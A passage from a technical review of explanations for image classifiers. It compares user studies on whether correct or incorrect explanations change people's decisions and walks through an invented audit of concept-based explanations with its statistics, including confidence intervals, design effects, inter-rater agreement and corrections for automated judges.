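Wrong explanations can also make people less accurate after they stop using the AI. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which people classified architectural styles with the help of text explanations. Incorrect explanations reduced their accuracy both while they worked with the AI and when they later did the task alone. Similarly, someone who reads an explanation that wrongly says bramblings have black bills all year may later misidentify one.

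### Why the studies differ

The three main studies differ in nearly every respect, including what the researchers meant by a correct explanation.

| | Kayser and colleagues | Bogani and colleagues | Morrison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 85 doctors and medical students | 342 people recruited online | 136 people, including 83 experts on birds |
| Task | Accept or reject one suggested finding | Choose between two sparrows | Name the species |
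| AI right | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Explanation | Text, heat map or both | Six concepts, fixed or editable | Sentence or three photographs |
| Meaning of "correct" | Radiologists find the information clinically correct | The concepts match the photograph | The sentence or photographs fit the species named by the AI |

Despite these differences, the studies found that explanations can harm users' decisions when a good explanation accompanies wrong advice or a poor one accompanies correct advice. The evidence is strongest for the X-rays, where it covers both cases. Among the birdwatchers, it is strong only for photographs, and for the sparrows it rests on the exploratory analysis of concept errors.

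The studies' results differ more on whether explanations increase over-reliance. Textual explanations of X-rays increased it, but in the email study by Bogani and colleagues, concepts seemed to reduce it. When the model misclassified an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label (p = .047). The same comparison for the sparrows shows no such benefit.

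Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of being right. In five experiments with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easy to check. Paying people more for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

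This would explain why text helped so little with the X-rays. Checking whether a cloudy area suggests pneumonia takes almost the same skill as making the diagnosis, whereas anyone can see whether a sparrow's chest has stripes. Bogani and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that concepts should help most when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and interact with the model. But the theory doesn't explain why concepts gave better protection against wrong answers on emails, where they were more subjective, than on sparrows.

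The sparrow task was also unusually easy to explain, with only two species and six concepts. If the screen showed the usual 112 concepts for CUB, users would probably not check them all and could easily miss the wrong ones.

### Useful explanations can be false

An explanation can improve people's decisions without containing any information about the image or the classifier. Suppose people identify 70% of birds correctly on their own, the classifier identifies 90%, and each of the classifier's answers comes with the sentence "The evidence for this species is very clear." If the sentence persuades people to accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 90%. A researcher who compared only average accuracy would conclude that the explanations were successful.

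In the sparrow study, the groups shown concepts did better than the group without help, even though some of the concept names were doubtful. Bogani and colleagues had renamed some concepts to make them easier for participants to understand. The detector trained on CUB's labels for "buff nape" (a yellowish-brown back of the neck) was shown as "warm-coloured eyebrow", and the one trained on "brown crown" (the top of the head) was shown as "crested head". An eyebrow is a different body part from a nape, and a crest is a shape rather than a colour, so users who read these names were seeing the output of detectors trained to find something else.

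An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to how the AI reached its answer. None of the three studies tested whether the AI had based its answers on what the explanations described. In the X-ray study, an explanation that mentioned a real cloudy area could help a doctor even if the classifier had relied on something else, such as a medical device in the image.

Conversely, a true and faithful explanation may not help anyone. An expert may already know what it contains, and a layperson may not recognise the features it names. If the classifier wrongly labels a bird a brambling because it relied on snow in the image, the faithful explanation "because of the snow" will help a user who finds this suspicious but mislead one who thinks snow is good evidence for a brambling.

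### Predicting the classifier's answers

Other user studies measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Kayser and colleagues consider it arguably the closest measure of whether a model is fully transparent to its users, but hard to apply in radiology, where predictions are nuanced and explanations complex. They also cite earlier research in which people's preference for an explanation did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's output.

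Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, describe three stages. The user first learns what the task is and may receive a general explanation of the model, such as the most important concepts for each class. Next, the user studies examples with the model's answers and, if the test calls for it, an explanation of each. Finally, the user has to predict the model's answers for new examples. The score is the share of correct predictions:

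simulatability = number of new examples for which the user predicts the model's answer / number of new examples

The new examples must come without explanations, because an explanation could reveal the answer. Anyone who knows finches will guess "brambling" from "orange breast, white rump" without understanding anything about the classifier.

The score also needs a baseline. If a birdwatcher and a classifier both identify 95% of the birds correctly, they will agree on at least 90% of them, even if the birdwatcher knows nothing about the classifier. A comparison group therefore has to see the same examples and answers without explanations. Reporting the score separately for birds that the classifier gets wrong also helps, because knowledge of birds does little to help people predict its mistakes.

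Such studies need many participants, so Poché and colleagues used language models instead of people. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. They tested only classifiers of text, such as film reviews, and they stress that language models do not replace studies with people. Mayne and colleagues also used models to predict other models' answers. A good score from a language model does not guarantee that the explanations would help people, because the model may detect patterns in a long list of concepts that a person would miss.

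Asking users to predict the classifier's answers is a better test of an explanation's faithfulness than measuring whether it improves their decisions, because an explanation can't pass merely by persuading people to accept the answer. But an explanation that gives the wrong reason can still pass. If the bramblings in the test photographs usually stand among seeds, a user who believes that the classifier relies on seeds will predict its answers well, even if the seeds have no effect. The test therefore needs photographs of bramblings without seeds and of seeds without bramblings, because the wrong reason leads to wrong predictions only on those.

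## Carrying out an audit, with a worked example

An auditor of textual explanations measures what share of the stated concepts are in the images and what share influenced the classifier's decision. Small choices about sampling and counting can change either share by several percentage points, so the auditor should make them before seeing any results.

### The steps in order

1. Fix the claim to be tested. The auditor writes down which versions of the classifier and the explanation tool the audit covers, which images the result should apply to, when a concept counts as present, and how large an effect counts as influence.
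2. Sample images, including misclassified ones. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a random sample of 80 images will contain about 16 mistakes.
3. Split each text into single statements that a person can check. "A brambling, because of the mottled orange breast and the seeds" becomes "the breast is mottled", "the breast is orange" and "there are seeds". Absences such as "no red crest" need a separate count.
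4. Have at least two people judge each statement against the image, without seeing the model's class or each other's answers. Someone who has just read "brambling" may confirm the white rump from memory.
5. Compare with a baseline that guesses concepts from the predicted class without using the image. The judges should get its statements mixed in with the real ones, so that they can't tell which is which.
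6. Change each named concept, make a control change of the same size, and compare the effects. Masking, image editing and influence scores are possible methods, each with its own errors.
7. Probe for leakage by predicting the class from the concept scores alone, as in the calculation of the bypass gap. With 200 classes, a probe needs thousands of images, far more than people can judge by hand.
8. Report the results for each concept, and separately for right and wrong classes.

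The measures need checking too. Besides using the missing-labels and extra-labels tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, an auditor can run a measure twice and compare the results. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, citing a correlation of 0.9 between the two runs as the usual minimum. They rejected four measures as unreliable, including one based on a language model's guesses.

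### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tool explains a bird classifier by listing the five concepts with the highest scores for each photograph. The classifier is right 80% of the time, and the auditor samples 64 photographs it classified correctly and 16 it misclassified. That gives 80 photographs and 400 statements.

The influence test has to work for false statements as well. If the body hides the white rump, there is nothing in the photograph to cover, so the auditor removes the concept from the classifier's features instead. Li and colleagues, who work mainly on language models, give a formula for this. If h is the list of features and v is the direction that the tool uses to score the concept, the features without the concept are

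h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v

For h = (2, 1) and v = (1, 1), vᵀh is 3 and vᵀv is 2, so h′ = (0.5, −0.5), which scores zero on the concept. The auditor runs the rest of the classifier on h′ and records how much the predicted class's lead over the next-highest class falls. The auditor then repeats the measurement for 100 control shifts, each moving h the same distance in a random direction. A statement's concept counts as having moved the decision if removing it lowers the lead more than at least 95 of the control shifts do.

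The control has to match the size of the change as well as the number of concepts removed. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) tested a classifier of toxic comments by switching off the ten concepts that most supported its answer. The probability of "toxic" fell by 0.347 on average, compared with 0.003 for ten random concepts. But only about 22 of the model's several hundred concepts were noticeably active in a typical comment, so switching off ten at random usually removed almost nothing.

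The invented audit gives these results:

| | Moved the decision | Did not move it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of the photograph | 205 | 123 | 328 |
| False | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| Total | 235 | 165 | 400 |

Of the 400 statements, 328 (82%) are true and 205 (51%) pass both tests. A careful reader with the photograph could spot most of the 72 false statements, but could not pick out the 123 true statements that had no detectable influence, such as the one about the seeds under the brambling.

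### False statements that moved the decision

Under the 95-out-of-100 rule, about 5% of concepts with no special influence will pass by chance, which would be about 4 of the 72 false statements. Since 30 passed, the tool seems in most of those 30 cases to have found something that affected the classifier but given it the wrong name. For instance, the direction called "white rump" may respond to snow, or to another part of the bird, as when the model of Saralajew and colleagues recognised wings by the head.

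These 30 statements are the most useful to a developer. The auditor should first have someone recheck the photographs, in case the judges missed a small feature, and then sort the statements by concept. If 12 of them concern the white rump and all 12 photographs show snow, the auditor should next replace the snow and see whether the score falls. If it does, either the concept needs a new name or the classifier needs training photographs without snow. The 42 false statements with no detectable influence suggest a different repair, because the fault is probably in the explanation tool rather than the classifier.

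Some of the 205 statements that passed both tests may have the same fault, for example if the direction called "striped wing" responds to the head. The 51% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the share of statements that give a real feature as a real reason. To find the faulty statements, the auditor has to edit the named feature in the photograph, here the wing, and check whether the score and the lead fall.

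### How precise the percentages are

A different sample of photographs would have given slightly different results. If the 400 statements were independent, the standard error of a share p and its 95% interval would be

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

interval = p ± 1.96 × SE

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends these formulas for language model test scores. Here SE = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 0.0192, so the interval is 82% ± 3.8 points.

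However, five statements about one photograph are not independent. If the classifier has mistaken a distant bird for another species, several of them are likely to be false together. The design effect D corrects for this:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of statements per photograph, and ρ is the correlation between statements about the same photograph. ρ is 0 if these statements are no more alike than statements about different photographs, and 1 if they are always all true or all false. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* uses the same formula for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. The auditor has to multiply the standard error by √D.

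With ρ = 0.2, D = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the interval widens by a factor of √1.8 = 1.34, to about ±5 points, or 77% to 87%. This is the interval the auditor would get from 222 independent statements. The interval for the 51% that pass both tests is ±6.6 points, or 45% to 58%.

The correction can be much larger. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller measured a standard error three times that given by the simple formula. Miller therefore advises also reporting the number of groups, which for this audit would be "400 statements from 80 photographs".

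Adding photographs reduces the margin of error more than adding statements per photograph does. With the same ρ, 400 statements would give ±4.1 points if they came from 200 photographs and ±6.3 points if they came from 40.

In a real audit, nobody knows ρ beforehand, but the auditor can avoid estimating it by resampling. The auditor draws 80 photographs at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, keeps all five statements for each, and recalculates the share. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this. If several photographs show the same bird or the same patient, the auditor has to draw them as one group.

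### Results by class, baseline and concept

| | Classifier right (64 photographs) | Classifier wrong (16 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 320 | 80 |
| True | 276 (86%) | 52 (65%) |
| True and moved the decision | 180 (56%) | 25 (31%) |
| False but moved the decision | 14 (4%) | 16 (20%) |
| True statements from the baseline | 252 (79%) | 48 (60%) |

The explanations are less accurate when the classifier is wrong. With the same design effect, the 21-point difference has an interval of about ±15 points, so 16 misclassified photographs are enough to show that a difference exists but not how large it is.

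An auditor who wants a better estimate could take 40 photographs that the classifier labelled correctly and 40 that it labelled wrongly. The auditor would then need to weight the two groups when calculating the overall share, because mistakes make up only a fifth of the classifier's normal output. The weighted share is 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 65% = 82%, whereas a plain average would give 76%.

The baseline got 300 of its 400 statements right, or 75%, without using the photographs. The tool's lead is only 7 points. Both sets of statements concern the same photographs, so the auditor can compare them photograph by photograph, which is more precise:

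SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The two standard errors, with the design effect included, are 2.6 and 2.9 points, and r is the correlation between the two scores across photographs. If r is 0.5, the interval for the lead is 7 ± 5.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would widen it to ±7.6, and the lead could then be due to chance. Either way, knowing only the predicted species is enough to get most of the 82%.

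Results for single concepts rest on small numbers. If "orange breast" appears nine times and is true each time, the simple formula gives 100% ± 0, which is clearly too confident. The Wilson interval, which Chandrahas's software also calculates, avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For nine out of nine, the interval runs from 70% to 100%. An auditor who tests 60 concepts at the usual 5% level should also expect about three to look unusual by chance, and has to correct for this. The correction can matter even with large samples. After Chandrahas applied one to nine language models' scores on a 14,042-question test, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant.

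### When the judges disagree

Suppose the two judges in the invented audit gave these answers:

| | Second judge: true | Second judge: false |
|---|---|---|
| First judge: true | 308 | 20 |
| First judge: false | 20 | 52 |

They agree on 360 of 400 statements, or 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both answer "true" most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the expected chance agreement:

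κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, 0.90. P_e is the agreement expected if each judge answered at random but kept the same share of "true" answers, which is 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70. Kappa is therefore 0.66. If half of the statements had been true, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that this effect becomes noticeable once one answer accounts for more than 60% of cases, and that an alternative, AC1, is less sensitive to it. AC1 would be 0.86 here. Reporting agreement separately for each answer is more informative. For "true" it is 2 × 308 / (2 × 308 + 40) = 94%, and for "false" it is 2 × 52 / (2 × 52 + 40) = 72%. The judges are less reliable about false statements, so the count of 30 false but influential statements is less certain than the count of true ones.

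A third person settled the 40 disagreements, judging half of the disputed statements true, which brought the total number of true statements to 328. If that person had always chosen "false", the share of true statements would be 77%, and if always "true", 87%. This range is as wide as the sampling interval, and adding photographs would not narrow it. Clearer definitions might narrow it, for example a rule for how much orange a breast must have to count as orange.

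Agreement also doesn't prove that the judges are right. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes reliability, which is agreement between raters, from validity, which is agreement with a known right answer. Two birdwatchers will recognise a brambling even without being told the model's answer, and both may then tick "white rump" out of habit when the photograph doesn't show it. The auditor can catch this by including some photographs in which the rump is certainly hidden.

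### "Cannot tell" answers

Judges need to be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as "yes" or "no", because a forced choice hides their doubts. They may be unable to tell because the part is hidden, the photograph is too blurred, the phrase is vague or they don't know what a nape is. They should mark the reason on the form, because different reasons call for different treatment. If the part is hidden, the statement fails, because the explanation mentioned something that the photograph does not show. If the judge doesn't know the word, someone else should judge the statement.

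The workers who labelled the CUB birds could mark how certain they were. But Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that workers gave only one mark for a whole group of concepts, such as all the wing colours, so nobody can tell which colour a worker doubted. Researchers also have to decide what number "probably" stands for, and that choice affects their results. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels in which people gave a probability for each concept.

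When a blurred photograph or a vague phrase leaves a statement undecided, there is no right rule for counting it, so the auditor should report the result under each rule. Suppose 16 of the 72 statements counted as false were undecided. Leaving them out gives 328/384 = 85%, and counting them as true gives 344/400 = 86%.

Forced answers can also distort the choice of an automated judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial language models as judges of toxic comments. The model that best matched people's forced answers, which is the usual basis for choosing, performed 34% worse than the one they chose with a method that allows for comments with more than one reasonable answer.

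### Automated judges

Two people can judge a few hundred statements, but auditors tend to use a language model or a VLM for many thousands. Ranjbar and colleagues used automated judges to audit the concept names of their text classifiers, which sort comments by emotion or toxicity and news by topic. The classifiers learn concepts without names, and language models name them afterwards. For each of 300 concepts, the automated judge received the name and the texts that activated the concept most and least, but not the class labels. It judged each concept three times.

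At least two of the three passes accepted 65% of the names under a strict rule and 71% under a looser one. One concept named "Politics" responded mainly to sports results and injuries. Agreement between the passes was moderate, with a kappa under the strict rule of 0.67 for emotions, 0.64 for news and 0.47 for toxicity. Kappa fell to between 0.35 and 0.56 when the judge's scores were sorted into four categories, one of which was "unclear". These figures compare the automated passes with one another, not with people, so a mistake made by all three would count as agreement. The evidence was also all text, whereas a judge of image explanations has to interpret a photograph as well.

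Automated judges of text about images have been compared with people. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions of visual puzzles. Because GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, *VRIQ* added a second judge from another company, Claude Opus 4.8. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), experts checked about 300 of Gemini's judgements on single claims about images and found 87% of them correct. Automated judges agreed less about omissions than about false claims, so auditing what the explanations leave out would need more human work.

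A judge's 87% accuracy is less useful than it appears. Suppose the judge is right about 87% of true statements and 87% of false ones, and 82% of the statements are true. It would wrongly mark 0.82 × 0.13 = 10.7% of all statements as false and correctly mark 0.18 × 0.87 = 15.7% as false. About 40% of the statements it marks as false would be true, and it would accept only 74% of all statements, although 82% are true.

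Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction for the share. If the judge accepts a share p of all statements, recognises a share q₁ of the true ones and rejects a share q₀ of the false ones, the estimate is

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this is (0.737 + 0.87 − 1) / 0.74 = 82%. The correction doesn't identify which statements the judge got wrong, so people would still have to check any list of false but influential statements.

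To estimate q₀ and q₁, people have to label some of the statements. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an interval less than ten points wide takes about 200 labels, so for an audit of 400 statements people may as well judge them all. The correction is also unstable when the denominator is small. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the denominator can differ greatly between the models being judged. For one judge of biology answers, it was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same q₀ and q₁ for both models can make the worse one look better, so an auditor who compares two explanation tools needs separate human labels for each.

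The instructions also matter. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), a small language model compared claims with descriptions of video frames. It rejected all 40 claims under strict instructions and accepted all 40 under milder ones. The system's way of producing descriptions is worth copying, because the vision model describes the frame without receiving the claim and so cannot simply agree with it. However, the description may leave out a small feature that is in the frame.

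### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which is limited to a system's outputs, from white-box access to its internal workings. *Access Denied* (2025) places grey-box access between the two. An auditor who gets concept scores has grey-box access.

| Access | What an auditor can test |
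|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the statements are true; whether they beat the class-based baseline; whether editing a visible feature changes the answer more than a control edit does; whether repeated runs give the same reasons |
| Concept scores as well | Whether a score falls when its feature is covered; how often a concept with a given score is present; how well the scores alone predict the class; if the auditor can edit scores, whether a falsely detected concept moved the decision |
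| The full model | Whether removing a concept from the features lowers the class's lead; what the hidden vectors contain beyond the displayed scores; which neurons or image patches produced a score |

The auditor in the invented example could have found the 72 false statements with access only to outputs, but not the 30 that affected the decision, because an image editor can't remove a feature that isn't there. If the system returns a class name without a probability, editing visible features reveals only effects large enough to change the class. Still, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least access to outputs, because it provides direct evidence about the system. Tests that use only outputs also keep working when the developer changes the model's design.

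Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results. For textual explanations, the most useful items are the concept labels used in training, which show whether concepts were labelled per class or per image, and the instructions to any language model that writes the final text. An instruction to leave out objects that don't fit the class, as in the neuron pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues, would be hard to discover from the texts alone.
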